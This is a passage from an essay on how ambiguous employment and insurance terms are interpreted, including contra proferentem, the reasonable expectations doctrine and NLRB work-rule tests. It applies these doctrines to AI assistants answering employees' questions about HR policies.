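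That is a moderate result on one politically charged subject. Some of the human readers may also have reported what they wanted the university to allow, much as Farnsworth's subjects did with statutes. Still, the simulated readers did far better than a model that rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7. Asking the model to imagine how people might disagree did not fix its ratings. An HR department would therefore learn more by testing "service" on a career break, a sabbatical and a long illness than by asking an assistant whether the word is ambiguous.

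### Model disagreement and legal ambiguity

A panel of models can disagree about a clear rule. If one agent had refused the vice president's dismissal order and another had obeyed it, the entropy of their responses would have been 1, the highest possible, even though the handbook had only one reasonable reading. Rewording the question can also produce disagreement.

Models can also agree about an unclear rule. In one of the airline certificate tasks, all three models failed all four of their runs, usually by withholding the certificate. If Cao is right that both readings were defensible, a panel of these models would have shown almost no disagreement about an ambiguous clause. Arbel and Hoffman's six models also shared some of their wrong answers.

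The legal standard depends on whether a reading is reasonable, not on how many readers choose it. A rule may be ambiguous even when the models split 4–1, if the dissenting model gives a sound argument, and a 3–2 split may not indicate ambiguity if two models overlooked a definition in an appendix. The 3–2 split would still rank as more ambiguous if measured by entropy.

A panel can show HR which rules to examine, but a person has to examine the reasons. Cao offers a useful three-part test: the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause really is unclear or silent on the point, and a competent human could defend the same decision. The third part comes close to what a judge would ask, although a judge would also want to know what the parties understood at the time.

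Suppose HR gives five models the complete leave policy and the same facts about an employee's career break. In three of the answers, she has earned the extra day. The fourth applies an eight-year requirement, which is a misreading, so HR should disregard it. In the fifth, "service" means time worked. That reading fits the words and a competent HR officer could defend it, so the policy is ambiguous even though most of the answers favour the employee.

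HR should also run the question several times. A model that switches between the two readings for no stated reason adds little evidence that the rule is unclear. There is more evidence if two models consistently produce different readings and each supports its reading with the text.

The person who reviews the answers may have a stake in the result. Since a court may read an ambiguity against the drafter, an employer would rather find one in a vendor's terms than in its own handbook. If an employee representative reviewed the handbook answers, or the vendor reviewed the invoice answers, the employer would find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient reading as the AI's mistake.

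## Contra proferentem: reading ambiguity against the drafter

Under contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one who puts forward", a court resolves an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text. If "seven years' service" could mean time employed or time worked, and no other evidence settles the question, the court rules against the employer because it chose the phrase, and the employee gets her extra day.

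Section 206 of the Restatement contains the usual American version of the rule. When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party who supplied the words "or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". According to the official comment, a drafter tends to protect its own interests more carefully than the other side's and is more likely to know where the wording is uncertain. It may also leave a term obscure on purpose and decide later which meaning to assert.

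### Before or after the other evidence

Most courts use the rule only when the text and outside evidence leave the meaning unclear. Wendy Ann Steller lost a case against her former employer, the retailer Sears, for this reason. Ghodoosi and Kastner (2024), in *Big Data on Contract Interpretation*, describe how she claimed both disability payments and workers' compensation, then signed a settlement after a court-ordered conference. She understood the settlement to cover only the disability claim and argued that any ambiguity should count against Sears. In 2010 a California appeals court held that the rule applies only when outside evidence does not resolve the ambiguity, and that she had settled both claims.

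According to an outline from the Association of Corporate Counsel, a group for in-house lawyers, courts are divided on whether to apply the rule before or after considering evidence from outside the contract. Courts in insurance cases often apply it first. Once they find a policy ambiguous, they may rule for the policyholder without hearing what the insurer's staff meant.

The order matters a great deal to an employee because the employer holds most of the outside evidence. If the rule comes last, HR can search its files for anything that supports its reading of "service". Applying the rule first makes those files irrelevant, including any that would have helped her.

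### A rule of policy

The US Supreme Court examined what kind of rule contra proferentem is in *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked a Lamps Plus employee into disclosing tax information about some 1,300 colleagues. Someone then filed a fraudulent tax return in the name of one of them, Frank Varela, who sued on behalf of the group. He had signed an arbitration agreement when he joined, so the company wanted him to arbitrate alone. The agreement covered "any and all" disputes about his employment but did not mention group claims. A federal appeals court found it ambiguous, read it against the company under California law and allowed the group to arbitrate together.

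The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. In the opinion (available on FindLaw), Chief Justice Roberts described contra proferentem as a last resort that courts use only when they cannot tell what the parties intended, so it cannot be evidence of that intent. He noted that the Restatement groups section 206 with rules on fairness and the public interest rather than with its rules on meaning. Federal arbitration law requires parties to actually agree to group arbitration, and the majority held that a rule of public policy could not replace that agreement.

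Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the agreement allowed group arbitration. She argued that even if it was ambiguous, it should be read against the company that drafted it, because every state has this rule, California applies it to all contracts alike, and the company could have barred group claims in its own form. She mainly objected that federal law gave the Court no reason to displace an ordinary state rule. The decision leaves that rule in place for a leave policy, where group arbitration is not at issue.

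Roberts's description should affect how an assistant words its answer. An assistant that tells an employee "the policy counts career breaks as service" claims to know what the policy means. If its only basis for that reading is contra proferentem, it should tell her that the policy is unclear and that a court might resolve the doubt in her favour.

### A retired widower remarries

In *Viles v. VT State Colleges* (1998), the Vermont Supreme Court applied the insurance version of the rule to a handbook. Perry Viles was a widower when he retired in 1993, aged over 60 and with more than ten years' service. He remarried in 1995 and asked the colleges to provide health insurance for his new wife, Barbara. Under their handbook, an employee who met certain age and service requirements received, "upon retirement," lifetime medical and dental insurance "for self and spouse."

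The colleges argued that "upon retirement" settled everything as of the retirement date, including whether there was a spouse to insure. Viles replied that the phrase fixed only the date for measuring age and service. The trial judge thought the colleges' reading was unambiguously right.

On appeal, the judges found both readings reasonable. The colleges had also argued that the word "employee" excluded people who had already retired. But the next paragraph in the handbook used the same word for someone who had become disabled, and covered that person's spouse without specifying when the couple had to have married. Their lawyer added that a retiree who was married on the retirement date could later obtain cover for a new spouse after a death or divorce. The judges had difficulty finding that distinction in the wording, and their impression was that nobody had thought about marriages after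 retirement.

They then ruled for Viles outright, because the handbook resembled an insurance policy in three ways. The employer had written it and could best avoid the ambiguity, employees could not bargain over it, and most of them took the job long before retirement, when they were not thinking about the details of retirement cover.

The court did not order a trial on what the colleges had meant, whereas the Minnesota judges in *Hall* sent an ambiguous disclaimer back to a fact-finder. Viles would have had a weaker case under Minnesota's approach, because the colleges could have had the people who wrote the benefit testify.

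The judges cited courts in Colorado, Georgia and Illinois that had also read employment documents against the employer. But they also reasoned that courts read pension plans generously, and that the colleges were at least partly a government agency, whose personnel policies might deserve the generous reading that courts give some public regulations. A private employer could argue that the point about government agencies does not apply to it, although the main reasoning would.

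### When the plan lets the administrator decide

Many American health and pension plans contain a clause that largely removes the rule by giving the plan's administrator discretion to interpret its terms. A federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs most plans that private employers offer. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should interpret such a plan for themselves unless it grants this discretion. If it does, they ask only whether the administrator's reading was reasonable.

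An ambiguous term has at least two reasonable readings, so the administrator can often choose the cheaper one and win. Many federal appeals courts therefore decline to apply contra proferentem to these plans. If Viles had been covered by one, the colleges' reading would probably have stood, because the Vermont judges called it reasonable.

This deference has limits. Judges consider the conflict of interest when the administrator also pays the claims, and several states restrict discretionary clauses in insurance policies. A claimant might also object if a plan gave discretion to a committee but an AI system rejected the claim without any member looking at it. In that case, it is doubtful that anyone used the discretion the plan granted.

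An employer might add "HR's interpretation is final" to its leave policy. Ordinary paid leave that an employer funds from its own accounts usually falls outside ERISA, so the employer could not count on the deference available under that law. A state court would decide how much weight to give the sentence under contract law.

### German and European rules

German law has a firmer version of the rule. Under section 305c(2) of the Civil Code, doubts about the meaning of standard business terms count against the *Verwender* (user), the party that presents them for the contract. German courts still try to interpret the clause first and apply the rule only if serious doubt remains between tenable readings. A reform that took effect in 2002 extended the Code's controls on standard terms to those used by employers, with allowance for the special features of employment law. The controls do not cover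 collective agreements or agreements between an employer and its elected works council.

In the European Union, Article 5 of Directive 93/13 requires traders to write consumer contract terms in plain, intelligible language and provides that, when a term's meaning is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. This is stronger than the Restatement's rule, which applies only "generally". But the directive's preamble excludes employment contracts, so employees have to rely on national law.

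The favourable reading in Article 5 does not apply when a consumer group challenges a term before any particular customer is in dispute. Otherwise a trader could defend a bad clause by pointing to its mildest meaning while still sending it to customers who would assume the worst. The same reasoning suggests that an AI system auditing a leave policy should look for the harshest reading an employee might plausibly accept and ask HR to reword the clause to rule it out. If an employee later asks about the clause and it has not been corrected, the AI should use the more generous reading.

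### Does the rule make drafters write more clearly?

Justice Kagan defended the rule partly because it promotes clarity, since a party that bears the losses from its unclear wording has a reason to fix it. Whether an employer does so depends on how much the fix would cost and how often the unclear wording causes a loss.

A hypothetical employer expects 100 people to ask about career breaks before it next revises its handbook. Each extra day of leave costs $300. Rewriting the clause to expressly exclude breaks would cost $4,000 in legal fees and staff time.

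If the company's assistant reads the ambiguity against the employer, all 100 employees receive the day, at a cost of $30,000. The employer would save $26,000 by rewriting the clause, which gives it a strong incentive to do so.

Now suppose the assistant always reads the clause for the employer. It refuses all 100, and five of them challenge the refusal. Each wins, because the person who finally decides applies contra proferentem. Each case costs the employer $300 for the day and $400 in staff time, so the total is 5 × $700 = $3,500. That is less than the price of rewriting, and the clause stays unclear. In general, leaving it alone costs:

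L = n × c × (v + d)

Here n is the number of people affected, c is the share who challenge a refusal, v is the value of the benefit and d is the cost of handling a dispute. With these figures, rewriting pays only if more than 5.7% of employees challenge a refusal.

| What the assistant does | Employees who get the day | Cost of leaving the clause unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it against the employer | 100 | $30,000 |
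| Reads it for the employer; 5% challenge | 5 | $3,500 |
| Explains both readings; 30% challenge | 30 | $21,000 |

The legal rule is the same in each row, but few employees benefit from it when the assistant hides the ambiguity. In this example, telling employees that there are two readings restores most of the incentive, even though the assistant doesn't award anyone a day. The 30% is a guess, and it could be much lower in a workplace where people are afraid to complain.

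AI could also make rewriting cheaper. If a model helped HR produce a good clause for $500, the employer would save money by using it in all three cases. But someone would still have to notice that the old clause was unclear.

Clearer drafting also has mixed effects on employees, since the new clause denies the extra day to anyone with a career break. Employees gain only the knowledge of how the rule applies to them, which may help them decide whether to take a break.

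There is little direct evidence on whether contra proferentem changes what companies write. Michelle Boardman argued in *Contra Proferentem* (2006) that insurers often keep unclear clauses even after courts have read them against the insurer, because the rulings give the words a known meaning and a new clause would bring new risks. The insurer can price the old clause accurately, but a customer who reads it is no better informed.

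Other research on standard forms suggests that drafters can be slow to respond to unfavorable rulings. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied a clause in government bonds that a Belgian court had interpreted in an unexpected and costly way in 2000. Lawyers kept using the clause for years. The dispute tested the same assumption, that a surprising ruling leads people to rewrite their forms, although it was not decided on contra proferentem.

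Some forms do change. In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor followed 264 consumer software licences for seven years and found that 39% had altered at least one significant term and that the licences, on the whole, became more favourable to sellers. Companies can evidently revise their forms when they want to, but this is not evidence that legal penalties for ambiguity caused the revisions or made the text easier to understand.

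Courts may also be applying the penalty less often. Ghodoosi and Kastner used machine learning to analyse California contract cases and found signs that judges were relying more on the words of the contract. Contra proferentem does not apply when a judge finds a handbook's wording clear.

### Power, risk and uniform meaning

Courts also justify the rule as fairness between parties of unequal bargaining power, which Chief Justice Roberts described as its main basis. This reasoning fits a handbook well, but the drafter isn't always the stronger party. If a five-person payroll firm writes its service terms for a global retailer, contra proferentem resolves ambiguities in the retailer's favor. Williston's treatise, which Roberts cites, allows the rule's force to vary with the parties' sophistication and how much they negotiated. An AI system checking a small vendor's invoice would need to know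 about both.

The rule also does little to limit an employer's power to write harsh terms. If a policy clearly denies a benefit, a court has no ambiguity to resolve, and relief from the clear wording requires a different doctrine, discussed in the next section.

A third justification is that the drafter can spread the cost, as insurers do routinely. Health insurance for Barbara Viles might have been a serious expense for one retired couple, but the colleges could spread it across their whole benefits budget. The argument is weaker when the dispute is over a single day of leave, which an employee can usually do without, or when the employer is a ten-person company without a large budget. Even a large employer may recover the money by offering smaller benefits later, so that colleagues pay part of the cost.

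In a *University of Colorado Law Review* article, Horton doubts all the usual justifications for the rule: that it discourages ambiguity, corrects unfairness or redistributes wealth. He argues that each depends on improving standard forms, but that most consumers ignore the fine print and those who read it cannot value the terms accurately. He thinks a better reason for the rule is that it gives mass-produced contracts a uniform meaning. Courts that read the form against its drafter before considering outside evidence do not have to investigate what each customer knew.

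His criticism applies to many employees, who are no more likely to study a leave policy than a software licence. But an employee can now ask an assistant about a single clause when it matters to her, so unclear wording may affect decisions even if nobody reads the whole handbook.

Uniformity is an attractive goal for an assistant that answers thousands of people from one policy, but it does not by itself justify favoring the employee's reading, because an assistant that refused everyone the extra day would be just as uniform. Favoring the employee requires one of the other arguments, and the most persuasive one for a handbook is that the employer could have prevented the ambiguity with a few words.

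### Who is the drafter?

An HR officer may now ask a language model for a leave policy, skim the result and publish it. If the model wrote "seven years' service", no human chose the phrase. The employer should still count as the drafter, because section 206 covers the party from whom a writing "otherwise proceeds", and staff received the policy from their employer. German law reaches the same answer more directly by looking at who presents the terms. Trans-Lex's collection of principles for international trade also refers to the supplying party, in its entry *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* (2016).

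This result also makes practical sense. The employer could have read the draft, asked the model what "service" meant and changed it. The model's developer did not know that the employer would use those words and has no contract with the employee about her leave. If HR could escape the rule by delegating the writing, it would lose its incentive to check the text when checking is most needed.

The rule can also count against employees who use AI. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft an agreement about working from Portugal for "the summer", and her manager signs it unchanged. She supplied the words, so a court could read "the summer" against her if the parties later disagree about September. That would be harder to justify than reading a handbook against the employer, because her employer is the stronger party and could have corrected the draft.

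An employer that copies a template supplies its terms to staff just as if it had written them, even if a software vendor or HR association is listed as the author. An assistant should therefore not assume that a document's recorded author is its drafter. If the template was defective, the employer may have a complaint against the firm that sold it, but that is between the two companies.

Negotiated vendor terms are more complicated because one contract can have several drafters. The vendor may have written the payment clause while the customer's lawyers rewrote the one on late fees. California's statute refers to the party who "caused the uncertainty to exist", which points to whoever wrote the disputed words, even if the contract is on the other party's letterhead. An AI system would need the earlier drafts to apply that test. Commercial contracts often state that both sides drafted them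 jointly, so that neither can rely on contra proferentem. That may be true after weeks of negotiation, but it would be false in a handbook that employees first saw when they started work, and a court could well disregard it.

A clause that a union negotiated normally has no single drafter. The colleges in *Viles* pointed out that Vermont's labour board had denied insurance to a later spouse under similar language in their collective agreement. The Vermont Supreme Court replied that the agreement had extra wording that helped the colleges and, more importantly, that both sides had drafted and bargained over it. When such an agreement is unclear, a court infers the parties' intent from their situation, motives and aims, and need not favour the employee.

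Two people at the same college could ask almost the same question and should get different answers, because one is an administrator covered by the handbook and the other is a professor covered by the collective agreement. An assistant that searches both documents might quote whichever clause more closely matches the question. It needs to establish which document covers the person before deciding whether to resolve an ambiguity in anyone's favor.

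Sometimes the final agreement keeps one side's exact words. If an agency accepted AFGE's model clause on AI in disciplinary cases unchanged, it could argue that any ambiguity should count against the union as the drafter. An arbitrator might be receptive, but the agency had a chance to question the wording.

### Rules that protect other employees

Contra proferentem works best when a dispute has two sides and one of them wrote the text. Workplace conduct rules often involve a third person. For example, a policy might ban "repeated unwelcome messages at work". An employee sends a colleague six messages on a Saturday, after she has asked him to stop. "At work" might mean during working hours, or it might cover messages between people who know each other from work.

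Reading the policy against the employer cannot give it one meaning, because the rule gives opposite answers depending on who complains about the employer's decision. If the employer disciplines the man who sent the messages, the rule favours him. If his colleague asks the employer to act and HR refuses because the messages came on a Saturday, the rule favours her, since she did not write the policy either.

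In *A Charitable Reading of Grey Holes*, Bagchi proposes that courts should instead interpret an ambiguous written term as complying with background legal duties. Employers in many countries must deal with harassment among their staff, including some harassment outside working hours. Under her approach, the policy should cover the Saturday messages if excluding them would leave the employer in breach of that duty. This requires knowing the local law, and it would not help with a dispute about an extra day of leave where no statute grants one.

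A broad reading may be right for protecting the colleague but a poor basis for dismissing the sender. HR could tell him to stop, and could separate the two at work, without first deciding that he broke an unclear rule. Whether HR may punish him depends partly on whether he could have known that weekend messages counted, a question covered later under fair notice.

Safety rules raise the same problem, and the timing of the question matters even more. A factory may require workers to disconnect a machine before "cleaning" it, without specifying whether clearing a jam counts. If a worker asks the assistant beforehand, it should tell him to disconnect the machine and ask a supervisor to clarify the rule, because a colleague who restarts the machine could injure him or someone else. If the employer later wants to suspend him for clearing a jam with the power on, he has a fair argument that the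 rule did not clearly cover clearing jams. If the assistant applied contra proferentem when he asked beforehand, it would give him the less demanding rule when following it could hurt someone.

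## The reasonable expectations doctrine and the employee as reader

The rule that an unclear clause is read against its drafter does not help an employee when the clause is clear. Suppose the first page of a leave policy promises "an extra day after seven years' service", and the definitions on page 40 say that service means "months in which the employee received pay". An employee who took an unpaid career break has no ambiguity to rely on, though she may never have thought to check page 40.

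Under the reasonable expectations doctrine in American insurance law, a court may give policyholders the cover they reasonably expected even if the policy's wording excludes it. Robert Keeton, a Harvard law professor, gave the doctrine its usual form in a 1970 article, quoted in *Narrowing the Frame* (Schwarcz, 2025). Keeton wrote that courts would honour the "objectively reasonable expectations of applicants and intended beneficiaries", even though "painstaking study of the policy provisions would have negated those expectations".

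In the strong form of the doctrine, a reasonable expectation prevails over clear text. In the weak form, a court uses the policyholder's expectations only to choose between the possible meanings of an ambiguous term. The weak form can give a policyholder less than contra proferentem would. In a 1986 Minnesota case that Schwarcz describes, the court read contradictory terms in a car insurance policy against the insurer and allowed $25,000 for each vehicle the policyholder's company owned. The total was $1,675,000, more than almost anyone buying that policy would have expected.

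### A burglary that left no marks

The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted the strong form of the doctrine in *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual* (1985). The creamery kept the farm chemicals it sold in a separate building, which the manager locked on a Saturday night in April 1977. By Monday morning, someone had stolen chemicals worth $15,587.40, apparently by loading them onto a truck parked inside and driving out through a sliding door. Padlocks were missing from a storage bin, but the building was undamaged. Investigators concluded that no current or former employee had taken part.

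The creamery was insured against burglary for up to $20,000. The policy defined burglary as a theft in which someone forced a way in or out and left visible marks at that spot. There were no such marks, so the insurer refused to pay. The creamery's board members had never read the policy, which they kept in a safe. The manager had started reading it but gave up because he could not understand it. The insurance agent was certain he had mentioned the requirement, but he could not say when, and nobody at the creamery remembered him doing so.

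The trial judge ruled for the insurer. On appeal, Justice Wahl considered three ways in which other courts had avoided the definition, and rejected all of them:

- Some courts had called it ambiguous, but she found it "clear and precise".
- Others had looked at its purposes, which were to prevent staff from faking burglaries and to encourage customers to lock up. Neither concern arose here, but Wahl was uncomfortable with this approach because an insurer may choose which risks to cover.
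- A third group had treated visible marks as only one way of proving a burglary. She thought this ignored the definition altogether.

She held instead that the definition was really an exclusion, and that the insurer could not use it to defeat the creamery's reasonable expectations. A business that buys burglary insurance wants protection against skilled thieves as well as clumsy ones. To decide whether an expectation is reasonable, a court should consider how clear the wording is, whether anyone told the customer about an important but obscure condition, and whether the public generally knows of it. Customers still have some responsibility to read their policies.

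Four justices accepted the result but not this reasoning. Justice Simonett, joined by the other three, would have applied the doctrine only to an ambiguous policy, and he thought this one was ambiguous.

The definition of service on page 40 resembles the burglary definition. The employer put a major limit on the benefit where few people would look for it, and most employees would not guess that "service" depends on being paid. The employee's case would be weaker if HR had explained the limit to her when she applied for her career break.

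### What the agent said

In the Arizona Supreme Court case *Darner Motor Sales, Inc. v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co.* (1984), Joel Darner's company rented out cars and promised customers, in its rental form, $100,000 of liability cover for any one injury. When Darner saw that his renewed policy gave renters only $15,000, he called the insurer's agent. By Darner's account, the agent told him not to worry, because a second policy would raise the limit to $100,000. Darner never read the second policy, which he compared to a book. It had the higher limit, but its definition of "insured" left renters out. A renter later injured a pedestrian, who recovered $60,000, and the insurer paid only $15,000 of it.

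The lower courts ruled against Darner because he had received an unambiguous policy and had not read it. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed. According to a guide from the Arizona law firm JSH (2025), it held that in some circumstances a policyholder may use an agent's oral statements to show that the real bargain differed from the printed form. But the court also recognised that most people come to expect their policy to cover every loss. *The Reasonable Expectation Doctrine* quotes the court as requiring more than "the fervent hope usually engendered by loss".

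Three years later, in *Gordinier v. Aetna*, the same court listed four circumstances in which it would refuse to enforce even a clear standard term. As JSH summarises them, any one is enough:

1. A reasonably intelligent consumer who tried to read the term could not have understood it.
2. The customer did not receive full notice of the term, and it is unusual, unexpected or takes away most of the apparent cover.
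3. The insurer did something that would make a reasonable customer think the policy provided cover.
4. The insurer did something that led this particular customer reasonably to think so.

The last two are the most relevant to an AI assistant, because they concern what a company does outside the document.

### How far courts follow the doctrine

At least a dozen states adopted the doctrine after Keeton's article, but Schwarcz reports that by 2019 only Hawaii and Alaska still embraced its strong form. The highest courts of Florida, Michigan and Utah have rejected the doctrine entirely, and New Jersey's has limited it to language too technical or confusing for a reasonable consumer to understand even when focusing on it. H2O's online casebook note *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual Insurance Co* says the Minnesota decision "has not stood the test of time well". It adds that Keeton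 was describing what judges already did, and that some courts mistook his description for a recommendation.

In *Carlson v. Allstate* (2008), the Minnesota Supreme Court itself limited *Atwater* to extreme cases in which an obscure provision removes coverage the customer reasonably believed he had bought. Arizona is harder to classify. Schwarcz cites a 2022 decision there as restricting the doctrine to ambiguous language, but JSH's guide, published in late 2025, still lists the four circumstances in which courts can refuse to enforce clear terms.

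Outside insurance, section 211 of the Restatement contains a similar rule for standard forms. A term is not part of the agreement if the drafter had reason to believe the other party would have refused to sign if they had known about it. *Rejecting Word Worship* (Stempel and Knutsen, 2021) cites a leading treatise reporting that courts apply this rule "warily", mostly to ambiguous or inconspicuous language. An employee could therefore argue that page 40 does not bind her, but in most states she should not count on winning.

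The weak form has much wider support, and an assistant can use it with more confidence. If the employer had not defined "service", the assistant would have good reason to prefer the meaning an ordinary employee would expect "seven years' service" to have.

### Does the doctrine rewrite contracts?

The main objection to the strong form is that it lets judges rewrite contracts. Insurers set premiums according to the risks they agree to cover. If an insurer charged less because it excluded burglaries that leave no marks, a court that includes them gives the creamery something it did not pay for, and future customers may pay more. Outcomes are also harder to predict when judges have to decide what a customer would have expected. *A Reasonable Approach to the Doctrine of Reasonable Expectations* argues that Keeton's broad version confused most courts and that judges should limit the doctrine to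 the contract's language and the surrounding circumstances.

Defenders reply that the customer never meaningfully agreed to the fine print. French (2017), in *Understanding Insurance Policies*, points out that policyholders cannot change the terms, receive the policy only after buying it, and often have no real choice about buying. State regulators can reject unfair wording, but he argues that they rarely do. On this view, the creamery agreed to buy protection from burglars, and a court that enforces the bargain is not rewriting it.

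However, research that French cites also shows why the doctrine needs limits. It found that 33% of consumers wrongly believed homeowners' insurance covered floods, and 37% thought it covered a break in the sewer line on their property. If a common belief were enough to create coverage, insurers would owe payments they had never included in their prices. An expectation is easier to defend when the insurer helped create it, for example through the name of the policy or an agent's assurance.

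Whether the employer caused an expectation also matters for leave. Many new employees may assume that unused days carry over to the next year, but only because they did at their last job. The belief that seven years' service earns an extra day comes from the employer, who put it on the first page. Employees also can't get back the years they worked while believing it, whereas an insurance customer who discovers an unwelcome exclusion before any loss can often buy other cover.

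### Whose expectations count at work

Keeton's formula covers "applicants and intended beneficiaries", so it protects people who never signed the contract. In the workplace, they would include a candidate reading a recruiting page and a retiree's spouse who relies on the health plan. HR's expectations would count for little, because HR wrote or adopted the definitions.

A policy that applies to everyone is best read as an ordinary employee in that workforce would understand it when she needs to look up the rule, regardless of what a payroll specialist might know.

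American benefits law already requires employers to write for ordinary employees. Under ERISA, the administrator of a health or pension plan must give participants a summary that the average participant can understand and that is accurate and complete enough to inform them of their rights and obligations. Labor Department regulations require the administrator to consider the education of typical participants, which usually means avoiding jargon and long sentences and giving examples. The administrator must describe limits and exceptions at least as prominently as benefits. If enough participants can read only the same foreign language, the summary must include a notice in that language offering them help.

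Describing a benefit on page 1 and its main limit on page 40 would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Ordinary paid leave usually falls outside ERISA, but an employer could still have its assistant follow the rule. Whenever the assistant mentioned the extra day, it would then say in the same paragraph that unpaid months do not count.

In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), an employer had misled its staff about how a new pension plan would affect their benefits. The US Supreme Court held that a summary of a plan is not part of its terms, so employees could not simply enforce the summary. It added that judges might have other remedies, including rewriting the plan to correct the deception, which the lower courts later did. An AI assistant's answer about a leave policy can likewise mislead an employee without changing the policy.

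### The employee who fears for her job

American labor law uses a more cautious reader as its standard. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay and working conditions. In *Stericycle* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, had to decide when a work rule's potential to discourage such activity makes the rule unlawful.

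The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who is subject to it, depends on the employer economically, and is thinking of acting with her colleagues. She has good reason to avoid anything the rule might forbid. If she could reasonably read the rule as forbidding protected activity, it doesn't matter that a harmless reading is also reasonable or that the employer meant no harm.

According to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*, the General Counsel, who prosecutes cases before the Board, must prove that a work rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board then presumes that the rule is unlawful. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not.

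This test is used to decide whether an employer may keep a rule, not what the rule means. For example, a ban on sharing "confidential company information" may be unlawful because an employee could reasonably fear that it stops her from comparing salaries with a colleague. But if her employer disciplined her under the rule for doing so, she could still argue that salaries were never "company information".

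An assistant that confused the two questions might assume the rule means what she most fears and tell her not to discuss her salary, which would discourage activity the law protects. The assistant should instead tell her that federal law generally protects conversations about pay among employees like her, even if the confidentiality rule appears to forbid them.

The Board may soon read workplace rules as a different hypothetical employee would. On September 11, 2026, its General Counsel, Crystal Carey, filed a brief in a case about the software company Atlassian, asking the Board to overrule *Stericycle*. Under her proposed test, as the National Law Review describes it, the General Counsel would have to prove that an "objectively reasonable employee" would see a possible interference with Section 7 rights. This employee knows his rights but interprets rules in light of his daily work and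 does not view every policy through labor law. The Board would consider the rule's purpose, examples and surrounding text, then weigh the employer's interests against the harm to employees' rights. A rule could survive even if it somewhat limited those rights.

Carey considered four of Atlassian's rules and found three lawful, including an instruction to "frame opinions, not demands". He found the confidentiality rule unlawful because the company's definition of confidential information included non-public information about employees and their compensation. An explicit ban on discussing pay would therefore probably be unlawful under either test. The choice of reader matters more for vague rules about civility or the company's reputation.

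Employers have a reasonable complaint about *Stericycle*. A lawyer quoted by SHRM in April 2026 said the decision left employers with effectively no safe harbours, and it is hard to write a civility rule that could not worry anyone. But Carey's reader may be unrealistic too, because he knows his legal rights. Someone who has never heard of Section 7 is more likely to obey the broadest reading of a rule than to discount it.

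The Board had not adopted Carey's test when the National Law Review published its account in the autumn of 2026, so *Stericycle* was still the test for work rules. By then the Board had a 3–1 Republican majority, and on September 23 it had vacated another precedent that Carey wanted to remove, on misconduct during protected activity. The article described rapid action on work rules as unlikely.

### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

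An employee who asks an AI assistant about a rule may never see the rule's text, so her expectations depend on the answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows what can follow when that answer is wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt visited the airline's website that day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

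Moffatt bought flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline argued that it could not be liable for information given by a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

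The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for the wrong answer but did not hold that the bereavement policy allowed late applications, so the policy's meaning did not change for other customers.

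The compensation was close to what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot had been right. In principle, compensation for this kind of claim puts people where they would have been without the false statement. Without it, Moffatt might have stayed at home or claimed the discount before flying. Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value and awarded the difference.

The decision has limited authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company with stronger evidence might have done better.

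Still, the reasoning could extend to employers. Rivers cited *Queen v. Cognos* (1993) for the elements of the claim. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada held an employer liable for careless statements in a job interview. An accountant had moved from Calgary to Ottawa for a project whose funding the company had not yet approved.

The United States has less guidance on HR assistants. A separate National Law Review article raises the question of whether an AI agent that writes from a company email address could bind the employer to a leave arrangement as a human agent could, but it gives no answer and cites no case. An employee might rely on promissory estoppel, which Chief Justice Gildea mentioned in *Hall*, or on apparent authority, which binds a company if its own conduct led someone reasonably to believe that its agent could make the commitment. The Restatement of agency law treats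 a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent, so a court might simply regard the assistant's answer as the employer's own statement.

### When an assistant has already answered

Suppose an assistant tells an employee in March that her career break counts towards the extra day, and she books a non-refundable hotel. In June, HR notices the definition on page 40 and corrects the assistant. The assistant must then decide what to do about its earlier answer.

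If the policy were ambiguous, the March answer would be a good reason to keep the generous reading for her, because her employer had endorsed it. But the policy is clear, so she needs something like the fourth circumstance on the Arizona list, in which the company's conduct led her to believe she had a benefit that the text denied. That rule comes from insurance law, and few states might accept it for a handbook, but it suits her situation well because her employer told her to use the assistant and she had no reason to search the definitions once it gave her a definite answer.

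Her expectation would be less reasonable if she had left out the career break and asked only whether someone who joined seven years ago receives the day. The employer should therefore keep a record of both the question and the answer. That record also protects her if HR later claims she gave incomplete information.

A human HR officer might make this mistake with a handful of people, but an assistant could repeat it to the whole workforce. In an invented example, 400 employees with career breaks receive the wrong answer before HR finds the error, and each extra day costs $300. Honouring the answer for all 400 would cost $120,000. If 60 of them have already taken the day or made plans they cannot cheaply cancel, protecting only those 60 would cost $18,000.

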